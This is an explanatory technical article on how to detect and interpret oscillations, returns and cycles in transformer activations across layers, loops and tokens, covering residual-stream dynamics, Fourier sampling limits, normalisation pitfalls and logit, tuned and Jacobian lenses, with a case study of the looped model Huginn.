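# Measuring oscillation and recurrence in transformer activations

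## Layers, loops and tokens as steps in time

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models, produces a long series of internal vectors called activations as it processes text. Researchers can record these vectors and study how they change. In some recordings, the activations seem to swing back and forth or circle back to an earlier state. The terms for this motion (oscillation, cycle, orbit) come from the theory of dynamical systems, in which a rule determines how a state changes from one time step to the next. A transformer has no built-in time step, so anyone who applies these terms to it must first choose one. A step could be a move to the next layer, another pass through layers that the network reuses, or a move to the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

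Researchers are interested in this question largely because a model's text reveals only part of its computation. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer, and developers read it to check how the model reached its answer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, estimated how much computation can escape this check by measuring the longest chain of elementary operations between one readable token and the next. Their upper bound is 4,490 operations in a row for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and 11,662 for the 27B version. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, used a slightly different definition and found that this hidden depth depends mostly on the number of layers in current open models. Designs that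 pass along hidden states instead of text could increase it greatly. Between readable tokens, a model might gradually refine one answer, return to an earlier stage of the work, or repeat the same computation, and its text may not show which.

### The residual stream

The model first looks up a vector, the embedding, for each token. Each layer then adds its output to that vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

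The layers come in blocks, and each block has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between tokens. For each token it compares a query vector with the key vectors of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds up the corresponding value vectors in proportion to those weights. The MLP sublayer (for multilayer perceptron) is a small feedforward network that treats each token separately. In the common layout, a normalisation step first rescales the input of each sublayer to a standard size. With the notation of *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers* (2025) lightly adapted, block l computes

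a(l) = h(l) + Attn_l(Norm(h(l)))

h(l+1) = a(l) + MLP_l(Norm(a(l)))

and collecting both additions into a single term gives

h(l+1) = h(l) + f_l(h(l)).

Here h(l) is the set of all the tokens' vectors, because attention makes each token's update depend on the others. After the last block, a final normalisation and an output matrix convert each vector into logits, one score for every entry in the vocabulary. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) writes out this last step in full, and the predicted next token is the one with the highest logit at the final position.

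Block layout varies between models. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) describes a block with four optional normalisations, two of which act on the stream itself after an addition. In a model that uses those two, the stream cannot grow freely with depth, and f_l must include the effect of the rescaling.

The stream's additive structure complicates the search for oscillations. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream has no privileged basis, because rotating every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, setting normalisation aside. A single coordinate may therefore swing up and down because of the choice of axes. They also saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons delete information by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added. A component of the stream would then rise at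 one layer and fall at a later one, which would look like part of an oscillation on a plot even though nothing repeats.

### Depth as time, and its limits

The update equation has the same form as Euler's method for approximating solutions to differential equations. A differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t) gives the velocity of a point at every place and time. Euler's method approximates the point's path by repeatedly taking the velocity at the current position and moving the point at that velocity for a short time Δt, so that x(t+Δt) = x(t) + Δt·F(x(t), t). With Δt = 1 and the layer number as t, this is the equation for a transformer block. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, started from this similarity in residual networks generally. They took the limit of more layers and smaller steps, and obtained a network whose output is computed by a differential-equation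 solver. *Understanding and Improving Transformer From a Multi-Particle Dynamic System Point of View* (2019) extended the idea to transformers, treating tokens as particles that move through space and influence one another. *ODE Transformer* (2022) describes a whole forward pass as several steps of Euler's method.

Treating layers as steps in time lets us describe changes in activations as motion. For example, *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues, 2026) defines the velocity at a layer as the length of the update h(l+1) − h(l), and acceleration as the change in velocity from one layer to the next. These quantities are well defined for any list of vectors. The claim that the list behaves like the solution of a differential equation goes further, and it has several problems.

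One difficulty is that large steps can produce oscillation that is absent from the differential equation. For example, the solution of du/dt = −λu, with λ positive, decays towards zero and never crosses it. A unit Euler step multiplies u by 1 − λ, so if λ = 1.5 and u starts at 1, the values are 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125, changing sign every time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) gives the general condition that, with step size η, the sequence converges only if ηλ is less than 2. Above 2, the oscillation grows.

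Smaller steps do not always bring a residual network closer to a differential equation. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, studied networks with N layers in which each update is multiplied by 1/N. They showed that the gap to the differential equation need not vanish as N grows unless the layers change smoothly with depth. In one counterexample, each layer has a single weight, alternating between +1 and −1, and adds the square of that weight divided by N. Every layer then adds 1/N, so the whole network moves its input by 1. In a differential equation that interpolates the weights linearly, the weight passes through zero between +1 and −1, so its square averages 1/3 and the input moves by only 1/3. The gap remains 2/3 however many layers the network has. They also trained a 300-layer network on a simple function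 of one variable and obtained trajectories that cross, which solutions of a well-behaved differential equation cannot do. They did prove that layers which start out similar stay similar in training and approach a differential equation, but only for linear layers with a small enough initial loss. That result does not cover ordinary transformers, which are not linear and have no factor 1/N in their updates.

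The more serious problem for studying cycles, though, is that each block of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so the map f_l changes at every step. When a single deterministic map repeats, one exact return proves a cycle, because the same state goes into the same map and everything that followed the first visit must follow again. This inference fails when the map changes. For example, suppose that four successive layers add (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) to a two-dimensional state. The state traces a square and returns exactly to where it started, but the fifth layer has its own weights and can send it anywhere.

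*Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports an experiment that suggests trained layers are far from being copies of one map. In Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, giving all the middle layers the weights of the centre layer damaged performance much more than skipping them. The hidden states drifted away from one another, which the paper attributes to the repeated layer pushing its input out of the representation space that the layers share. The experiment covers one model whose layers were not trained to repeat, but the result is what we would expect if each layer does a job suited to its position.

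Transformers also have few layers. Farid puts the number between 6 and about 100, too few for concepts that describe long-run behaviour, so any discussion of attractors along depth has to rely on finite-time versions. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, acknowledge that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks, but describe individual coordinates of the residual stream as tracing "unstable periodic orbits" across the layers. The phrase can describe the shape of a plotted curve, but that shape does not establish that a repeated map has a periodic orbit. Farid sorted about 200 papers by the dynamical concepts they deal with and found none that tested for limit cycles along the layers.

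### Where a state can feed back

A single forward pass of an ordinary transformer has no recurrence. Each block runs once, and its output goes to the blocks above it. A later layer may undo or resemble the work of an earlier one, but its output does not return to the earlier layer's input.

A looped transformer applies a stack of blocks, S, to its own output, so that h(t+1) = S(h(t)), where t now counts passes through the stack. Running two layers eight times gives sixteen layer executions with two sets of weights. Ordinary layers may come before and after the loop, and each of these runs once. Many looped models also feed the original input into the stack on every pass, which is called input injection. That input is constant for a given text, so each pass still applies the same map, and true fixed points and cycles are possible. Huginn, the model behind *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with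 Latent Reasoning* (2025), uses these passes to do additional reasoning without putting it into words.

Looping can also make a settled state look like an orbit. Blayney and colleagues prove that if the whole stack reaches a fixed point, every layer inside it reaches one too, though these fixed points may differ between layers. Recording every layer in order then gives a closed path that repeats exactly on each pass, while recording the same layer once per pass gives a constant. This is a cyclic fixed point, and the path closes because the list of layers starts again from the top. In an orbit in the stronger sense, activations at the same layer would still change from pass to pass.

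Every ordinary language model also has a different kind of feedback, which occurs during generation. The model produces a token, appends it to the text, and runs the whole stack of layers again. To save work, each block keeps the key and value vectors it computed for earlier tokens, and later tokens attend to them. These stored vectors do not create a loop through the layers, because a vector stored by block 10 enters a later token's computation at block 10 and can then influence only the layers above. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the chain of thought as the only way an ordinary transformer passes information from later layers back to earlier ones. This feedback is limited to the choice of one token at a time, which is often random. Proposals for a continuous chain of thought remove this limit by using the final hidden state as the next input.

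When tokens are the time steps, the state is also defined differently, as the entire context. The context gets longer with every token, so strictly speaking the state can never return to an earlier value. Farid notes that when a model starts repeating one phrase, the loop exists in a projection of the state onto the recent tokens.

### Fixed points, cycles and complex pairs

A linear map in two dimensions is enough to show most of the behaviour that the later methods look for. Take a state x with two coordinates and repeat x(t+1) = A·x(t), where

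A = r × [ cos ω, −sin ω ; sin ω, cos ω ]

with the semicolon separating the two rows. Each application turns the state through the angle ω, in radians, and multiplies its length by r. An eigenvalue of a matrix is the factor by which it stretches a vector whose direction it leaves alone. A rotation leaves no real direction alone (except at half and full turns), so the eigenvalues here are complex numbers, r·exp(+iω) and r·exp(−iω). They always come as such a conjugate pair when the matrix is real. The pair contains everything one needs: a full turn takes 2π/ω steps, and after t steps the length is r^t times what it was.

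Suppose r = 0.9 and ω = π/4 (45 degrees). Then all four entries of A have magnitude 0.636, the eigenvalues are 0.636 ± 0.636i, and the period is 2π/(π/4) = 8 steps. A state that starts at (1, 0) moves as follows.

| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Distance from origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 3 | −0.515 | 0.515 | 0.729 |
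| 4 | −0.656 | 0.000 | 0.656 |
| 5 | −0.418 | −0.418 | 0.590 |
| 6 | 0.000 | −0.531 | 0.531 |
| 7 | 0.338 | −0.338 | 0.478 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.000 | 0.430 |

After one turn the state points in its original direction but has lost 57% of its length, so the oscillation is damped. Over 32 steps, a typical number of layers, the state would complete four turns and shrink to about 3% of its starting length.

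The origin in this example is a fixed point, a state that the map returns unchanged. It is also an attractor, since nearby states approach it as the map repeats, and its basin (the set of starting states that end up there) is the whole plane. With r above 1, the state spirals outwards and the origin is a repeller. With r exactly 1, the state moves around a circle. At 45 degrees per step it returns to its starting point every eight steps, which makes it a period-8 orbit, and each point of the orbit is a fixed point of the map applied eight times. If ω is not a rational fraction of a full turn, the state stays on the circle but never returns to the same point. A real eigenvalue of −1 gives the fastest oscillation possible in a series of steps, a change of sign at every step, with period 2.

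Drift is a separate case, in which the state moves by the same amount at every step. An example is the map x(t+1) = x(t) + b, where b is a nonzero constant vector. This map has no fixed point, and the state never returns to an earlier value, even though successive states may point in increasingly similar directions as they grow.

When r = 1, a state pushed from radius 1 to radius 1.1 stays at 1.1 instead of returning, and even a tiny change in r turns the circle into a spiral. An oscillation that recovers from disturbance, called a limit cycle, requires a nonlinear map. Near a fixed point, however, a smooth nonlinear map behaves almost like a linear one whose matrix is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of outputs with respect to inputs. The fixed point attracts nearby states if all eigenvalues of the Jacobian have magnitude below 1.

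In a residual network, the eigenvalues of the update differ from those of the full step. If the update is linear, f(h) = M·h, the full step is h + M·h, so each eigenvalue μ of M becomes 1 + μ. Aubry and colleagues use an equation of this form, with one matrix for all depths, to approximate trained models. If M has eigenvalues ±0.5i, the differential equation dh/dt = M·h describes a point that circles forever with a period of 12.6 time units. The full step in the network instead has eigenvalues 1 ± 0.5i, with magnitude 1.118 and angle 0.464 radians, so the state completes a turn in about 13.6 steps and grows to about 4.5 times its original size.

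## Choosing the axis, the recording points and the test for a cycle

The same forward pass can produce a smooth curve, a zigzag or a closed loop, depending on which vectors you record, in what order and at what scale. It is safest to settle these choices, and the exact claim the plot should support, before looking at any plot.

### Four claims that need different evidence

People use "oscillation" for at least four different findings. In the table below, x(t) is the recorded state at step t along the chosen axis.

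| Claim | What the recordings must show | Possible along the depth of an ordinary transformer? |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuation | A number computed from x(t) rises and later falls, or the reverse | Yes |
| Return | x(t) moves away from an earlier state and comes back close to it | Yes |
| Periodic return | x(t+p) is close to x(t) for one fixed p, again and again | Yes, for as many repeats as the layers allow |
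| Attracting cycle | One map, applied at every step, carries a state through several different states and back, and nearby states approach the same path | No |

Activation measurements commonly fluctuate with depth, but a fluctuation is not necessarily a cycle. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) measured the effective rank of multiple-choice prompts at different depths, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a prompt's tokens differ. Across 14 models, the rank was lowest somewhere between the first and last recorded depths in 99.97% of 19,880 cases. With five recorded depths, shuffling the values would produce this result only 60% of the time, so the dip is real, but it occurs once and does not repeat.

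In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) computed the cosine similarity between each layer's output and the residual stream it adds to. The similarity is positive when the layer strengthens what is already in the stream and negative when it erases it. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity starts near zero, turns mostly positive, then mostly negative, and becomes positive again around the middle of the network. Csordás and colleagues interpret this pattern as a change in what the layers do, although the plot looks a little like a wave.

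To test for a return, one can compare the gap between two states with the distance covered in between:

R(t, p) = ‖x(t+p) − x(t)‖ / max ‖x(t+k) − x(t)‖, with the maximum over k = 1, …, p − 1.

R is near 0 if the state leaves and comes back. If the state moves in a straight line at constant speed, R is p/(p − 1), slightly above 1. The division matters because a state that hardly moves is also close to its earlier self.

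*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of activations that return without cycling. In a few tokens, usually the first one in the text, a handful of coordinates jump to extreme values at an early sublayer. They keep those values through the middle of the network and drop back near the end, when a late sublayer adds values of the same size with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the jump comes at the 4th of 64 sublayers and the cancellation at the 62nd. The coordinates return because of the weights of two particular sublayers, and no later sublayer repeats the jump.

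A return counts as periodic only if the state visits the same neighbourhood at least three times, because two visits give only one interval and nothing to compare it with. To show that a cycle is attracting, the researcher must know that the same map acts at every step, push the state off its path, and check that further applications of the map bring it back.

An ordinary transformer fails that last test along depth because its blocks have different weights. This is true even of the middle blocks, although models tolerate changes to them fairly well. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions, with most of the damage coming from changes at the two ends. Tolerating a swap doesn't show that the layers are alike, since adding vector b and then vector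 c gives the same result as adding c and then b, however different the two are. Deleting a middle layer also did more harm than swapping it, which suggests that each contributes something of its own.

By this standard, Fernando and Guitchounts' "unstable periodic orbits" are at most periodic returns of single coordinates. The abstract of their 2025 conference version doesn't use the phrase.

### How much a short series can show

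The length of the series depends on the axis. A series along tokens can have thousands of steps, and a looped model can provide one state per pass for any number of passes. The number of blocks limits the length of a series along depth.

The discrete Fourier transform writes a series of N values as a sum of waves that complete 0, 1, 2, … up to N/2 cycles over the whole series. With one state from each of 32 blocks, the frequencies are 1/32 of a cycle per block apart, and the available periods are 32, 16, 10.7, 8, 6.4 blocks and so on down to 2. A wave with a period shorter than 2 blocks gets fewer than two samples per cycle, so it appears as a slower wave, an effect called aliasing. For example, a wave with a period of 4/3 blocks, sampled once per block, gives the same values as a wave with a period of 4 blocks.

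Long periods are also hard to measure. A 12-block oscillation fits into 32 blocks only 2.67 times. Its frequency falls between two of those available, so the transform spreads its strength mainly over periods of 16 and 10.7 blocks. A coordinate that simply rises from the first block to the last can also be mistaken for a slow oscillation, because its strongest component has a period of 32 blocks. Subtracting a straight-line trend before the transform removes most of this component, but also part of any real oscillation that slow.

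| Model | Blocks | Frequency spacing (cycles per block) | Longest period that fits three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 0.063 | 5.3 blocks |
| Pythia 410M | 24 | 0.042 | 8 blocks |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.031 | 10.7 blocks |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 0.021 | 16 blocks |

These limits are optimistic, since the first and last blocks behave differently from the rest. Dropping four blocks at each end of a 32-block model leaves 24, so a 12-block period fits exactly twice. Recording after every sublayer doubles the samples to 64 and makes periods as short as one block visible. It doesn't make slow oscillations easier to resolve, because the series still spans 32 blocks and the frequencies are still 1/32 of a cycle per block apart.

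### The alternation between attention and MLP

In the common layout, each block has two distinct points for recording the stream, h(l) before attention and a(l) before the MLP. The state after the block is the same vector as h(l+1), the state before the next block's attention. Some models do not compute a(l). Lad and colleagues note that Pythia models run attention and the MLP in parallel, so the MLP's input does not include the attention output from the same block. A researcher can still compute a(l) by adding the attention output to h(l), but the model does not use it.

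Fernando and Guitchounts recorded both places in Llama 3.1 8B and interleaved them into one series of 64 states. Attention moves the stream less than the MLP does, and this difference is enough to produce an oscillation. If attention always adds 1 to some coordinate and the MLP always adds 3, the coordinate takes the values 0, 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 12 and never decreases. Its average rise is 2 per sample, and subtracting that trend leaves 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, −1, 0, which oscillates with a period of two samples, or one block. The step sizes 1, 3, 1, 3 alternate with the same period.

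Summary measures such as effective rank can alternate too. Eliasof recorded the residual stream around each sublayer in Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. At the layer where effective rank is lowest, attention raised it by about 5% and the MLP lowered it by about 7%. The rise and fall appeared in all six combinations of model and dataset. In Pythia, however, the state after attention would be one of those computed vectors.

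The simplest remedy is to keep one recording point per block. An alternation that repeats once per block then adds the same amount to every sample, so it only shifts their mean. Running the analysis separately on the 32 states before attention and the 32 before the MLP is a useful check, because an oscillation that spans several blocks should appear in both. If one needs the full series of 64, averaging each sample with the next cancels a steady alternation exactly and preserves 92% of the amplitude of an oscillation with a period of eight samples.

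Subtracting a separate mean for each recording point works less well, because the difference between the sublayers changes with depth. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, found that attention contributes more than the MLP to Qwen2's text tokens in the early and intermediate layers, while the MLP dominates in the late layers. An alternation like that reverses partway through the network, so subtracting a constant would remove it in one part and could strengthen it in the other.

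Mixing the stream with the sublayers' outputs builds a stronger pattern into the series. *LLM Hallucination Detection* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2025) takes four vectors from each layer: the attention output, the stream after attention, the MLP output and the stream after the MLP. It joins these into one series per coordinate, applies a Fourier transform and uses the strongest nonzero frequency as an input to a classifier that flags false answers. The stream vectors are running totals, while the attention and MLP outputs are single additions and usually much smaller, so the series tends to jump between large and small values in a pattern that repeats every four samples. The paper does not report which frequencies were strongest. The classifier beat the comparison methods on four question-answering datasets, but it could have done so by detecting the size of the stream relative to the outputs,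 even if nothing oscillates over several layers.

### Raw or normalised states

In the common layout, the raw stream tends to grow with depth. Csordás and colleagues explain that, before training, every sublayer's output has the same expected size because its input is normalised, and these outputs accumulate. *Peri-LN* (2025) warns that the growth can become exponential.

Growth can hide a rotation. Take a state that turns through 45 degrees per block and grows by 5% each time. After three turns it points in its original direction, but it is 3.2 times as long, so the distance between the two states is large. Dividing every state by its length reveals the return. Growth also gives the late blocks too much weight. At 5% per block, the last 8 of 32 blocks account for 57% of the series' total squared size, and a Fourier transform of the raw values mostly describes those. (In similarity scores,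 the same growth can pass for convergence.)

Normalising can also create a return. Suppose one coordinate stays at 1 while another jumps from 0 to 100 and later drops back to 0, like the extreme values that Sun and colleagues describe. In the normalised states, which are divided by their length, the constant coordinate falls from 1 to 0.01 and then returns to 1.

It therefore makes sense to analyse both versions and report which one shows the effect. The model's layout also matters. Some models, including the original transformer, normalise the stream itself, which keeps it from growing. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that Peri-LN, which normalises each sublayer's input and output, produces more regular magnitudes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with and without such an extra normalisation, which reduced the largest activation from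 3,818 to 520.

### A few very large coordinates

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes that a few coordinates in trained transformers can be hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. Such a coordinate can hide almost any change in the others. For example, suppose a state has 4,096 coordinates, with one fixed at 1,000 and the rest at plus or minus 1. If all the small coordinates reverse their signs, the cosine similarity between the old and new states is still 0.992.

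*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that between one and five coordinates drove the variation in similarity scores, and recommended standardising each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For a series along depth, pooling the means and standard deviations over all layers preserves any oscillation that is the same for every prompt, whereas subtracting a separate mean for each layer removes it.

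### Which token, and how many prompts

The extreme values sit on particular tokens, so the choice of token matters. When Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary entry of seven models in the first position, over 98% of the entries developed the extreme values. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that the length and direction of such a token's state stay nearly constant over the following layers and across different inputs. The first token is therefore a poor place to look for motion. The last token is the usual choice because its final state produces the prediction. Li and colleagues also got their best results at the end of the answer. But full stops and line breaks can develop the extreme values too, so a prompt that ends in one needs checking for them.

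Pooling tokens reintroduces the influence of the first one. If its state is 1,000 times as long as the others, it adds a vector 10 times the typical length to the mean of a 100-token prompt, while all the other tokens together add at most one typical length. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this token's effect on an entropy computed over the whole prompt, which is low when a single direction dominates the tokens' states. This entropy falls in the middle layers and recovers later. When they removed what the first MLP adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

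Averaging over prompts preserves features that occur at the same depth in every prompt, such as the jump in the first token, which occurs at a fixed layer in each model. It mostly cancels an oscillation whose peaks fall at different layers in different prompts. If the phases are random, the average of 1,000 equal waves has about 3% of the amplitude of a single wave.

An average can also contain a cycle that no prompt has. Suppose half the prompts produce a single bump at block 8 and the other half a single bump at block 20. The mean curve then has two bumps 12 blocks apart, which looks like the start of a 12-block period. Plotting some individual prompts next to the mean shows that each has only one bump. To find an oscillation whose phase varies across prompts, one can compute the Fourier transform of each prompt's curve and average the squared magnitudes, which do not depend on phase.

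## Reading predictions from intermediate layers

A researcher can apply a model's output matrix to an intermediate state of the residual stream and treat the result as the model's prediction so far. Doing this after every block gives a series of words and probabilities, in which an oscillation is much easier to spot than in the thousands of coordinates of the states themselves. But training fits the output matrix only to the last state, so some of the changes in the series may come from the decoding.

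### The logit lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace this method, the logit lens, to a 2020 post by a writer called nostalgebraist, who found that the decoded predictions in GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final one. It takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and save the stream h(l) at one token, usually the last, at every depth l.
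2. Apply the model's final normalisation to each saved state.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. Convert the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum.

As a formula,

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(h(l))).

The last state equals h(l) plus everything the later blocks add, and the logit lens leaves out those additions. If the later blocks add roughly the same vector to every state, the model can come to rely on it, and every reading taken before those blocks add it will be biased in the same way.

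Belrose and colleagues measured this error by averaging the lens's probabilities over a large sample of text and comparing them with the model's own average. They measured the gap as a KL divergence, which is larger the further one probability distribution is from another and zero when they match. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits, although the second model is 75 times larger. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. If the top token then switches to a plausible next word, the lens may have started working at that layer without any change in the model's prediction.

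### What to track from layer to layer

| Quantity | Value at layer l | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of token v | 1 plus the number of entries with a higher logit | It moves when other tokens' logits move, even if v's own logit is constant |
| Probability of v | p_l(v) | It hardly changes near 0 or 1, even when the logits change a lot |
| Entropy | −Σ p_l(v) log₂ p_l(v), summed over the vocabulary | It is the same for two confident but opposite predictions |
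| Changes of top token | Number of layers at which the top entry differs from the one before | Near-ties produce many changes |

Rank 1 is the best, so an upward spike on a plot of ranks means the token has fallen in the ranking. A few prompts can dominate the mean rank. If a token ranks first in 99 prompts and 50,001st in one, its mean rank is 501. The median, or an average of the logarithms of the ranks, describes the typical prompt better.

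Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and 15.6 bits when 50,000 tokens share it equally. The final normalisation alone can make it rise and fall. When one coordinate becomes huge for a few layers, normalising shrinks all the others, as in the earlier example. If the output matrix gives no weight to the huge coordinate, the logits move closer together and entropy rises until that coordinate drops back. The token ranks stay the same throughout, so it is useful to plot them alongside entropy.

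### Lenses that learn a correction

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, adjusts each state before decoding it:

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(A_l · h(l) + b_l)).

Each layer l has its own matrix A_l and constant vector b_l. Training adjusts only these matrices and vectors, leaving the model unchanged, to minimize the KL divergence between p_l and the model's final distribution. The resulting predictions were less biased than the logit lens's and closer to the final output. Removing individual directions from the state at layer 18 of Pythia 410M tested whether the lens uses the same information as the model. The directions that mattered most to the lens also tended to matter most to the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

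This lens revealed a real reversal in ordinary transformers. BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models were given a classification task along with examples with wrong labels. Accuracy decoded from the intermediate layers rose to a peak at an early layer, then fell to chance by the last one, which is a fluctuation rather than a cycle.

The choice of lens can change the sign of a correlation. Belrose and colleagues defined a prompt's prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top token stops changing, and compared it with how late in training Pythia 12B's answer to that prompt stopped changing. On QQP, a task of recognising duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

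A full matrix for every layer requires many parameters in large models. *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni, 2026) replaces it with a correction that acts on only a few directions, h(l) + A_l·B_l·h(l), where B_l compresses the state to r numbers and A_l expands them again. With 4,096 coordinates and r = 128, this needs about 94% fewer parameters per layer. Across OLMo, Qwen and Gemma models, the KL divergence from the final output differed from the tuned lens's by 0.12 to 0.15 on average. This difference is small compared with the divergence in early layers, but it could matter when two candidate tokens are nearly tied.

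Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, trained full tuned-lens maps on eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models to study how the maps change with depth. The directions on which a map acts most strongly were fairly stable through the middle of the network and rotated faster near both ends. Differences between the decoded predictions of neighbouring layers near the ends therefore reflect changes in the decoder as well as changes in the state. In all eight models, the trained lens's top token matched the model's final top token increasingly often at deeper layers. This agreement is averaged over millions of tokens, so it could hide reversals in individual ones.

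A tuned lens can also conceal a reversal, because its training rewards it for giving the final answer at every layer.

### A lens built from derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, avoid that incentive. Their Jacobian lens uses the derivatives of the last state with respect to an earlier one, which give the effect of a small change at layer l on the end of the network. They averaged these derivatives over a thousand texts, counting the effect on the same token and on all later tokens:

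J_l = average of ∂h(L, t′)/∂h(l, t) over texts and positions with t′ ≥ t

p_l = softmax(W_U · Norm(J_l · h(l))).

Here t and t′ are token positions and L is the last layer. If J_l leaves every state unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. In most layers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens predicted the model's next token less accurately than the logit lens did. The Jacobian lens is meant to find words that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if the model never says them.

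In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. At one of the copied tokens, the readings changed from layer to layer, going from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine", then to "seven", and finally to the next piece of the word the model was copying. The top token changed several times without returning to an earlier one, as one would expect from a calculation done in stages.

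The number of changes also depended on the lens. On a question that required two steps, the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then the answer, "red". The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only meaningless fragments below 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, and the intermediate steps did not appear among its top tokens. On such questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This suggests that the stages seen with the Jacobian lens were part of the computation.

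Gurnee and colleagues also report that the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens in the first third of Sonnet 4.5 came entirely from the constant vector b_l, and conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input there. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lombardo and colleagues, whose lenses matched the final top token in 28–33% of cases at the first layer (elsewhere they give about 20%). A lens that always predicted the same token would be very unlikely to match that often. However, the two studies used different models, and in both, the early readings are weak evidence that a prediction has changed.

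### Opposite oscillations in Huginn

The logit lens showed a striking oscillation in Huginn, the looped model introduced earlier. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Huginn works through arithmetic step by step without writing the steps down. The model has two opening blocks, a loop of four blocks called R1 to R4, and two closing blocks called the coda. On each pass, R1 receives the output of the opening blocks together with the state from the previous pass, and the first pass starts from random noise. With 16 passes, one forward run has 2 + 4 × 16 + 2 = 68 blocks.

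The questions were of the form "What is (9 + 8) * 2?", and the prompt told the model to return only the answer. The researchers decoded each state with the logit lens and with a second method, the coda lens, which sends the state through the model's own closing blocks first:

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(C(Norm(h)))),

where C stands for the two coda blocks.

The rank of the model's final predicted token, measured after every block and averaged over 100 questions, varied by large factors in a pattern that repeated every four blocks. With the logit lens, the rank spiked at R4 and was mostly low at the other blocks in the loop. With the coda lens, it dropped sharply at R4 and was high at the others. The top five tokens for one question on the last pass show the same contrast.

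| Block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| R2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| R3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| R4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

Across all 100 questions, nearly all of the coda lens's top-five tokens at R4 could begin a number, but virtually none at R1 and R2 could. The logit lens's top five included many tokens that could begin a number at R1, R2 and R3, but almost none at R4.

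The model's design explains part of this. In normal use, the coda receives only R4's output, so states from R1 to R3 are outside its usual range of inputs. The output matrix never receives R4's output directly. Lu and colleagues suggest that R4 may need an unusual format because its output has to work as input to both the next pass and the coda.

The pattern repeats every four blocks because the loop runs the same four blocks in the same order 16 times, and the decoder works better on some blocks' outputs than on others. This would happen even at a cyclic fixed point. The direction of the spikes depends on the decoder, so a spike at R4 under the logit lens does not mean that the answer disappears there and returns one block later. Recording the same block on every pass removes this pattern, and is also the way to look for Huginn's orbits.

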